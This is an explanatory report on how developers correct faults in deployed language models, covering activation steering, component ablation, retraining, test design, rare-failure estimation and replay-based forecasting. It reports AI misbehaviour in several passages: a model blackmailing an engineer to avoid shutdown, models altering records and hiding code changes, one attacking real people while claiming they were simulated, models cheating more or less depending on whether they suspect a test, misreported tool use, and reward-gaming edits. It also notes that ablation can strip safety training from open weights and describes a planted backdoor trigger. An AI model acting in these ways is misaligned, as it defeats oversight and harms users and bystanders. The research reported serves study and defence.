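Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, build a separate vector for each user from that person's past complaints. In each earlier conversation, they take the average internal activity *h*<sub>0</sub> during the model's first answer and subtract it from the activity *h*<sub>1</sub> during a later answer, after the user has asked for changes. They then average the differences over all *S* conversations:

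*v* = (1/*S*) Σ (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>).

Differences in topic should largely cancel out, while a repeated request, such as for shorter answers, should remain. When the user asks something new, the software adds *αv* to the activity in one layer, where *α* sets the strength. The model doesn't need to reread the old conversations.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users, each with 60 past conversations. A language model that knew the user's profile compared answers on new topics and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B from 1364 to 1605, equivalent to winning about four comparisons in five. A user's own vector beat other users' vectors by only 32 to 72 points, so much of the gain may come from changes that most of the simulated users wanted.

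A vector like this is much better for matching a user's lasting tastes than for correcting a single false statement, because averaging removes anything that appears in only one conversation. Applying it requires access to the model's internal activity, so users of a closed chatbot can't do it themselves. The developer may have to recalculate every user's vector after a new release. Wang and colleagues did not report whether steering made the model worse at other tasks. They warn that users may prefer flattery or false confidence.

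### Closing one route after another

A model can often produce the same unwanted statement in several ways, so blocking one of them may only change the wording. *From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps finding and blocking these ways until the statement stops appearing. The method needs only access to the weights and a description in ordinary words of the target, such as a claim about the model's identity.

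The method *closes* components, which means it sets their output to zero at every token. A component can be a unit that carries information between tokens, a single channel in an MLP, or an *expert*, a larger block that some models use only for certain tokens. Closing components can remove a statement from the model's output but can't replace it with a better one.

To find the right components, the method first uses a second language model to identify the earliest word that commits each unwanted answer to the target. It then estimates, for each layer, which direction in the first model's internal activity makes that word more likely. A component's score is how strongly it pushes in that direction in the unwanted answers, minus how strongly it does so in comparable answers without the target. The subtraction corrects for components that push towards many words regardless of the subject.

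The search starts in a late layer and works backwards. It closes each high-scoring candidate in turn, in addition to the components already closed, and reruns all the test questions. A candidate stays closed if at least one unwanted answer disappears and the total number of unwanted answers doesn't rise. (A second rule keeps some candidates closed even if closing them only makes the key word less likely.) If a new unwanted answer replaces an old one, the next round uses it as evidence. When Jin and colleagues tried to stop Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B from claiming to be Qwen, the model first switched to naming Alibaba. The claim disappeared once the method had also closed the components behind that answer.

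By then the method has usually closed more components than it needs to. A second stage reopens those with the lowest scores and keeps them open if the unwanted answers don't return and the model does at least as well on ten general tasks.

| Target | Rounds of removal | Components closed | Still closed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault in one layer | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Same fault planted in three layers | 52 | 315 | 148 |
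| Qwen's claim to be Qwen | 41 | 115 | 38 |
| GLM's false claim to be Claude | 18 | 23 | 4 |

To test whether the method could locate a planted fault, Jin and colleagues trained eight MLP channels in one layer so that the model wrongly labeled two different strings as equal whenever the prompt contained the phrase "harbor copper violin". Only one component stayed closed, and it was one of those eight channels.

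In a more natural example, GLM-4.7-Flash usually gave its own name when asked directly, but some questions consistently led it to say it was Anthropic's Claude. Closing four experts stopped this and changed its scores on three standard benchmarks by no more than about a point. The method succeeded in all nine attempts to remove a model's claims about its identity, the date its knowledge ends or how much text it can read.

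The evidence for complete removal is thin, though. In those nine attempts, the result was checked with only three questions that the search had not used. A model that still made the claim a quarter of the time would pass all three about 42% of the time.

How much removing a behaviour harms the model's other abilities depends on how widely the behaviour is spread through the model. Removing Qwen's identity lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 82.1 to 74.7, and reopening components brought it back to 79.1. With the fault planted in three layers, the score fell from 79.5 to 54.3 and recovered only to 64.5. Removing the models' refusals of one kind of request left two of the three set-ups about 20 points down. That experiment also shows that anyone who has a model's weights could use the method to remove safety training. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers of open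 models could spread safe behaviour through the whole network, so that removing it would badly damage the model.

### Facts, code and harmful behaviour

Edits work best when the correct output is known in advance. If a function has been replaced, the new one has a single name, and a program can check whether the model uses it. A new prime minister's name is also a single correct answer, although the consequences of the change are harder to cover. Mitchell told Stanford HAI that changing an attitude is less clear-cut, giving the example of a public chatbot that was consistently negative about vaccines. A developer might want it to be more positive, but there is no single right answer, and a model that praised every vaccine without reservation would also be wrong.

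Harmful behaviour has the same problem on a larger scale. Someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful, usually with the help of another model that makes mistakes. The abilities that produce harmful outputs also produce useful ones, so removing components or reversing training is likely to make the useful outputs worse too.

Holmen's case falls between the two. The statement that he murdered his sons is plainly false, but ROME needs a specific replacement answer, and the best one is that the model has no information about him. The edit would also have to work for rewordings of his question, where most methods are weakest.

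### Commercial models

All these experiments used models with public weights, and none of the papers reports an edit to a commercial chatbot in use. In 2024, OpenAI told Schrems that it could block his wrong birth date but not correct it, which suggests that the company did not then regard edits as a practical way to correct facts about one person.

The number of requests would be a serious obstacle. Mitchell expected that a model with many users might need hundreds to thousands of updates a day. AlphaEdit broke down at 5,000 edits, which it would reach in five days at 1,000 a day. A list of exceptions works better with large numbers of edits, but it keeps growing. Mitchell suggested periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the old model and its list together, then starting again with an empty list. The developer would then have a new checkpoint to test and release.

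## Finding the cause and releasing a corrected model

Directly editing a model's weights is still experimental, so a developer that wants a lasting correction usually changes the training data or reward for the next checkpoint. The developer first tries to reproduce the reported output, counts how often similar ones occur, and looks for the data or reward that caused them. It then changes that data or reward, retrains the model, and checks that nothing else has got worse before deciding whether to release the new checkpoint or keep the old one. This can take months, and the developer may not pursue a fault that affects only one person after finding how rare it is.

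### How a report reaches the right people

A complaint helps only if it reaches someone who can investigate the model. Ratings rarely reach such a person, because developers pool them. Written complaints are more likely to when many users describe the same problem. Employees who use the product can complain directly to the people who train the model.

Some developers also pay for reports. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company rewards anyone who finds a jailbreak technique of concern, and hundreds of people have taken part. In October 2026, it met its goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all those participants together. A false story about a private person isn't a jailbreak, so someone like Holmen would have to rely on a privacy request, a regulator or the press. Journalists can alert a developer to a problem, as in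 a scenario from O'Brien, Ee and Williams's *Deployment corrections* (2023), where a company's security team learns from investigative journalists that people are misusing its model.

Someone then has to work out whether the model is at fault. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) is Microsoft's account of a model that suggests changes while a programmer types. When Microsoft surveyed employees who were testing it, 16 described problems or improvements they wanted. Six of them complained about things like suggestions taking over the Tab key, which the editor controls, not the model. In a separate test, Microsoft stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form. Users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, with no change to the model's weights.

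To reproduce an output, the developer needs the same checkpoint and context, including the system prompt and any saved notes. The reporters who tested Holmen's question had neither. If OpenAI still had his conversation, it could have used it to rerun the question many times.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one mostly harmless fault through almost the whole procedure. ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

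After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that OpenAI wasn't alarmed.

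A few months later, users and employees noticed that GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures much more often. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which adds a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

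The prompt doesn't mention goblins, so it explains only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give outputs with either word higher scores, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

The remaining third of the mentions appeared in answers to people who had not chosen Nerdy. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the same weights produce every answer. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1% to 3%, a rate of 0.01% without it would have risen to about 0.03%.

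Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, which can pass a habit on to the next model. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, and suspicious numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The most direct test of this explanation would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and see whether it still overused goblins. OpenAI's account doesn't report such a test. But these words were concentrated in one personality, the reward favored them, and their use rose in parallel elsewhere. It is hard to think of another explanation for all three.

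OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex's system prompt. The instruction is in a file on the user's computer, and OpenAI published a command that users can run to remove it.

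A rollback would have been a poor remedy here, although it had ended GPT-4o's flattery within days. This habit had grown over several releases, so returning to a checkpoint without it would have undone months of other improvements.

About five months passed between the first measurement and OpenAI's published explanation, even though this fault was easy to trace because a program can count mentions of goblins in millions of answers. Invented crimes are harder to count, since an invented crime report uses the same words as an accurate one.

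### A small change to the training data

Once the developer knows the cause, it has to change the training without disturbing everything else. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for TuringThinker-7B, a small model already in use. The goal was to solve more competitive-programming problems rather than to remove an unacceptable output, but a correction would face the same constraints.

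Computing time was limited, so every new example had to replace an old one. The team could replace at most 2% of the roughly 650,000 examples about code, or about 13,000. The change they released contained 9,697 new examples, which replaced lower-quality code written by other models. They would accept the change only if the model improved on two programming tests and its scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, fell by no more than one point.

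They first looked for problems that the model failed on all nine attempts, spread over three runs. This avoids wasting effort on chance failures, but it also excludes rare faults. A question that gets a false answer once in 50 tries would almost never qualify.

One language model labelled each failure with the concepts needed to solve it, and another wrote 41,280 new problems about those concepts. Only 4,064 remained after the team removed duplicates and used a third model to reject flawed ones. A stronger "teacher" model then attempted each problem four times, at first producing only 3,412 usable solutions. Some problems had example tests that contradicted their instructions, and the teacher spent much of its effort rechecking constraints. Correcting the tests and stating the constraints at the start raised the number of usable solutions to 9,697. "Usable" meant only that the answer was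 valid Python code, so some of these solutions were probably wrong.

Rajbahadur and colleagues published controlled results for a subset of 3,412 examples, not for the full change. Adding these examples to the same continued training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 12.6% to 15.2% on one programming test and from 42.6% to 48.8% on the other. The larger gain came on the test the team had not used to find failures, which suggests the model learned more than the answers to particular problems. Scores fell by 0.3 points on MATH and rose by 4.4 points on AIME.

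The one-point limit is less precise than it sounds. If the AIME test has 30 problems, as the competition does each year, running it three times gives 90 attempts, and one more failure lowers the score by 1.1 points. The limit also applies only to what the tests measure, so a model that had begun to invent more facts about private people could still get the same scores on both mathematics tests.

### Rewriting Copilot's bad examples

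Microsoft's work on Copilot is closer to correcting a reported output, because it started from the model's own mistakes. In one recurring fault, the model wrote the right code in the wrong place. For example, when a programmer was adding a password field after the email field in several parts of a file, the model might put each new line before the email field. Microsoft's employees noticed this when they used the product, although neither the automatic tests nor the experiments with live users had revealed it.

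Microsoft searched earlier outputs for examples of the fault and had a language model rewrite them. A second check rejected bad rewrites with a short explanation, and the process repeated until each one passed. This produced 355 corrected examples.

In initial experiments, training the model to imitate these examples made no noticeable difference. Microsoft then reserved them for reinforcement learning, repeated each one five times, and added a separate grader that gave a score of zero to any answer with a misplaced line. The main grader already had 14 criteria to apply and often missed the fault. During this stage, the share of answers that passed the placement check rose from 73.2% to 76.9%. The gain is small and was measured on the training data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra examples from that of the grader.

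Microsoft also had to adjust the correction when it later trained the model to complete code as well. It added so much new material that it repeated the 355 examples 50 times instead of five, and these copies made up about a tenth of the new mixture.

Microsoft also tried adding a bonus to the reward for suggesting several related edits at once. Some models then added pointless edits, such as trivial comments, so Microsoft dropped the bonus.

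Before releasing a checkpoint, Microsoft puts it through a series of checks, each needing more resources than the last. The first is a set of 19 cases, drawn mostly from faults that testers had already found, which it runs on checkpoints taken every 100 training steps. Promising checkpoints go on to larger tests, then to employees, and finally to a small share of users. Microsoft did 173 runs of reinforcement learning and tested 14 candidates with live users to produce the first version of the model. The model passed 13 of the 19 cases before reinforcement learning and all 19 at the end, though Microsoft had picked the final checkpoint partly for this score.

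The second version passed 18. It sometimes duplicated code, as did every other checkpoint of that version that Microsoft tested. Microsoft judged that the effect on users was limited and released it anyway because it completed code more accurately. A developer can reproduce a fault, understand it, include it in the release tests and still decide to release a model that has it.

### When training fixes only the reported cases

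Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on cases just like a reported output, the obvious way to correct it, can nearly eliminate the fault in tests while leaving the broader problem in place.

Kutasov and colleagues started with fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly. In one, the model reads that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and it can use the affair to blackmail him. They considered whether some reward had encouraged this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model was an agent with tools.

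They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
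| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test helped surprisingly little until the answers also gave reasons for the behaviour. The team gave the model instructions about ethics when it wrote these answers, then removed the instructions before training on them.

The last row is the most useful result. In that data the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples look unlike the test. They still worked as well as 28 times as much data made to resemble the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each draft to follow its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour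 was 19%.

Training on near-copies of the test didn't improve results on the broader check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. After Anthropic trained it on near-copies, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test is risky because the developer can then no longer use it to notice that the problem remains.

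In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and in related experiments the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which documents of this kind they were trained on first.

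These remedies are incomplete. When Anthropic tested frontier models in a wider range of simulated workplaces, it found them altering records and hiding changes to code. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies models' internal activity, now spends more time looking for the causes of unwanted behaviour. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less helpful for finding these causes, since newer models can solve more problems without writing down the steps.

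A habit of mentioning goblins spread throughout ChatGPT, while the effects of training against blackmail barely spread. A word can fit into almost any answer, but learning to refuse blackmail in one story does little to stop a model from tampering with records in another. Developers can't yet reliably predict how far a change will spread, so they have to measure it on cases they kept out of training.

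Training on near-copies still makes sense for a narrow fault, such as the specific jailbreak Kutasov and colleagues give as an example. The false story about Holmen, though it looks narrow, was probably one case of a general tendency to invent biographies, so training on his question alone might do nothing to prevent false stories about other people.

AI agents can already do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on larger models, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. But the agents need a good test to work towards, and most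 individual complaints don't provide one.

### Withdrawing or restricting a model

Developers may have to restrict a dangerous model before a corrected one is ready. O'Brien, Ee and Williams drew up a plan for this in 2023 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping people make biological weapons, and borrowed much of their method from cybersecurity.

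Their plan includes five ways to restrict a model. A developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. The developer should decide in advance what would trigger each restriction and who has the authority to order it. The next stages are monitoring, carrying out the restriction, and a period of repair and review.

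In their scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests. This makes autonomous agents practical, and some people use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It keeps the limit in place for several months while it identifies the people responsible.

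In 2026, Anthropic combined several of these measures for Fable 5: broad filters, a temporary suspension and a plan to give verified researchers separate access. OpenAI imposed a much milder restriction when it removed the Nerdy personality, since this took away one feature and left the model running.

O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to hesitate to withdraw a model, because doing so costs money and reputation and competitors may not follow. Customers also come to depend on a model. The plan therefore recommends writing contracts that allow sudden restrictions and agreeing on substitutes for when a model becomes unavailable.

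Nearly all of these measures are too broad for correcting a single false statement. Shutting down ChatGPT would have stopped it from repeating the story about Holmen, but hundreds of millions of people would have lost a product that was working for them.

### Old versions and copies of open weights

A new checkpoint corrects only the products that use it. Developers often let operators keep a product on one fixed version of a model, and many operators prefer this because they have written and tested their prompts for that version. Their caution is reasonable, since Yoon and Kim found that correcting one step of an assistant can make the whole assistant worse. But these operators' users keep getting the old outputs, perhaps long after the developer has announced a fix.

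While the old version runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can filter its outputs or set a date for shutting it down. A shutdown forces operators to switch to the replacement, so they need time to test it first. An operator who learns of a serious fault can switch before that date or add its own filter.

A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected checkpoint, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can go on using it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their plan for this reason, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". One of their examples was Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Researchers were still running experiments on it in 2025.

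People also fine-tune open models and publish the results, so a fault in the original can survive in many variants with different names. Correcting the original doesn't correct the variants, so their owners would have to retrain or patch each one. Cheng and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can also undo a correction.

O'Brien's *Deployment corrections* (2024) suggests that governments could require developers of the most advanced models to keep control over access. That would make recalls possible, but outside researchers would lose the access they need to study and repair those models.

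If an open model had invented the story about Holmen, he could have asked its developer to correct the next version and asked each company running the old version to add a filter. But he could not have found the people who ran it on their own computers.

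## Testing whether a correction has worked

Any correction, whether a system prompt, a filter, an edit or a new checkpoint, needs testing. One good answer to the reported question is very weak evidence that it works, because outputs vary by chance. A proper test samples many answers to several kinds of question, and the tester should choose the pass mark before seeing the results.

### A test plan

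The plan below uses the false answer about Holmen as its example.

| What to test | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The reported input, repeated many times | His exact question, after the same earlier messages | Reliability |
| Rewordings, indirect questions and translations | "What happened to Holmen's sons?", in English and Norwegian | Generality |
| Longer conversations | The same question after 30 messages about other things | Durability |
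| Similar requests that the model should still answer | A question about someone whom a court did convict of murder | Locality |
| A general regression set, meaning a fixed collection of ordinary tasks | Writing, programming, mathematics and justified refusals | Locality |

The tester should run these tests on the finished product, with its system prompt, search and filters, and run the old version on the same inputs. If the old version also passes, the tests can't detect an improvement. The test questions also have to stay out of the training data.

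Testing a model on one wording of a request, however many times, can miss harmful answers to other wordings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. For the most harmful rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the chance was 19%.

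Long conversations test whether a correction lasts, because an instruction can lose its effect as the context grows. The developer also has to rerun the whole test plan on each new checkpoint, since a fault can return in a later model, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5.

### How many clean samples are enough

If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* samples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

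| Clean samples | Failure rate is below | Possible failures in 10 million relevant requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 50 | 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

"Relevant" requests are those that could trigger the fault. A common type of question may well be asked 10 million times a day, in which case 300,000 samples without a failure are still consistent with up to 100 failures a day. Very few people ask about Holmen, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 might be good enough for his exact question. If one sample fails, the test is still useful, but the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

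The samples have to be independent. If a tester writes 300 rewordings and samples each 1,000 times without a failure, the 300,000 clean samples bound the average failure rate only for those 300 wordings. They count as only 300 trials of the wordings that users will choose, so up to 1% of users' wordings could still regularly produce the false answer.

Small samples can also make a model look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

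### Comparing before and after

Suppose a developer tests a correction on 10,000 prompts that could trigger the fault and 10,000 similar but legitimate requests. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Old version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outputs | 40, or 0.40% (0.29% to 0.54%) | 4, or 0.04% (0.01% to 0.10%) |
| Wrongful refusals | 100, or 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) | 300, or 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) |

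Both changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because neither pair of intervals overlaps. The failure rate has fallen by 90%, but because only four failures remain, the true reduction could be from about 72% to 96%.

The failure rate before the correction must come from a fresh run of the old version. If the developer picked the prompts because they had just failed, many would pass on a second try without any correction. Choosing between several corrections causes a similar problem. If ten corrections all have a true failure rate of 0.1%, each should produce about ten failures in 10,000 samples, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one will produce five or fewer. The developer should test the chosen correction again on new samples.

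For every 10,000 risky requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, this correction prevents 36 unacceptable outputs and adds 200 wrongful refusals. It does more good than harm if an unacceptable output is more than 200/36, or about 5.6, times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. If users send 100 legitimate requests for every risky one, that threshold rises to about 560.

A false accusation of murder could meet even the higher threshold, because someone wrongly refused can look elsewhere, while the accused person may never learn who read the story. An unwanted joke wouldn't meet the lower threshold, so a developer trying to correct one should keep the old version or look for a narrower correction.

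### Estimating failures too rare to count

Sampling 300,000 outputs for every correction takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a prompt can have a measurable chance of producing a bad output even if it hasn't produced one yet. For a specific piece of text, the tester can calculate this chance by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives each token. For a broader fault, the tester has to sample many answers to each prompt.

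Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall linearly as the score increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For the riskiest prompt, −ln *p* shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The figures below are invented to show the calculation for a test of 1,000 prompts.

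| Share of prompts | Chance of failure is at least | −ln *p* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 9.21 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.91 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | 5.18 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | 3.89 | Forecast |

Each value of −ln *p* is 75% of the one above. Among 100,000 prompts of this kind, a developer should therefore expect about one to fail at least 2% of the time, even though no prompt in the test failed more than about once in 1,000 tries.

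Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using several Claude models. Across all test sizes, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as correct if the true value were between 0.1% and 10%. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous error.

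The method assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test. This is doubtful when people are trying to break the correction, because they change their prompts in response to what works. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so an unusual test set can also shift the forecast substantially. Jones and colleagues checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many prompts as the test contains.

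Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate the failure rate for each prompt with fewer samples. They use activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model, sample from that, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the real model writes a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version writes it once in ten. Each appearance in the unsafe version's samples then counts as 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, of a failure. In 1,000 samples the answer appears about 100 times, which adds up to 0.1 failures, or a rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 1,000 times would most likely show no failures.

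The method agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it to check a correction to a closed chatbot.

Newer methods remove some of these requirements. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly concentrates sampling on partial answers that seem likely to go wrong, but it still has to read the model's internal activity. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's answers, which they tested on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they generate the prompts with a second model, and caution that the resulting probabilities don't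 estimate how often a failure will happen in use.

An estimate of zero from any such method may be wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing estimators can fall to zero for the rarest failures, or be consistently too high or too low.

### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read 300,000 outputs, so testers usually have another model judge them, and automatic judges can miss errors that a person would catch. If a judge detects 80% of failures, 300,000 outputs that it marks as clean support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 80,000. If it always misses one kind of failure, more samples won't reveal that kind. A judge that isn't given the facts about Holmen might accept a new false story about him because it contains no murder.

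False alarms add up, as they do with filters. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs would flag about 300 of 300,000 samples from a model that produced no bad outputs.

Testers can measure the judge's errors by giving it examples that people have already labelled. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with an automatic monitor that looks for cheating by AI agents, comparing its verdicts with cases that staff had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, the institute treats the number detected as a minimum.

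### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when its context looks like a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

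A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the test of a correction only if it changes the model's output. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task that Claude Fable 5.2 could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is nearly as large as one that a developer might credit to a correction.

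Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and misstating what the test measured worsened them. A model that misunderstands what a test measures may therefore fail it for reasons that don't apply in real use.

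peralice's added line also mentioned what the benchmark measured, which partly explains why these results seem to conflict. Even so, a tester can't simply adjust every score in one direction. Anthropic's reporting doesn't establish the direction for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic gave little indication of how the behaviour changed.

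A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Testers can reduce this problem by writing prompts that look like ordinary requests, and can measure it by running the same prompts with and without a line that identifies them as a test. If the results differ, a pass is weak evidence that the correction works in ordinary use.

During one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning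 mentions a simulation.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test more realistic by using real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. Automatic graders count each kind of misbehaviour in these answers to forecast how common it will be after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

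For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, was correct in 7 of 13. The replays also looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. A separate model, asked whether each conversation was a test, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. Williams and colleagues report that the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

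A developer could test a correction by replaying conversations in which the old model failed, along with a random sample of others. The first group would show whether the fault had gone, and the second whether anything else had got worse.

The forecasts can still be badly wrong. One fault was "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. For GPT-5.4 overall, the replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, largely because many rates did not change.

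Replays also miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. OpenAI's sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of training, so a correction could fail in any of these groups without affecting the result.

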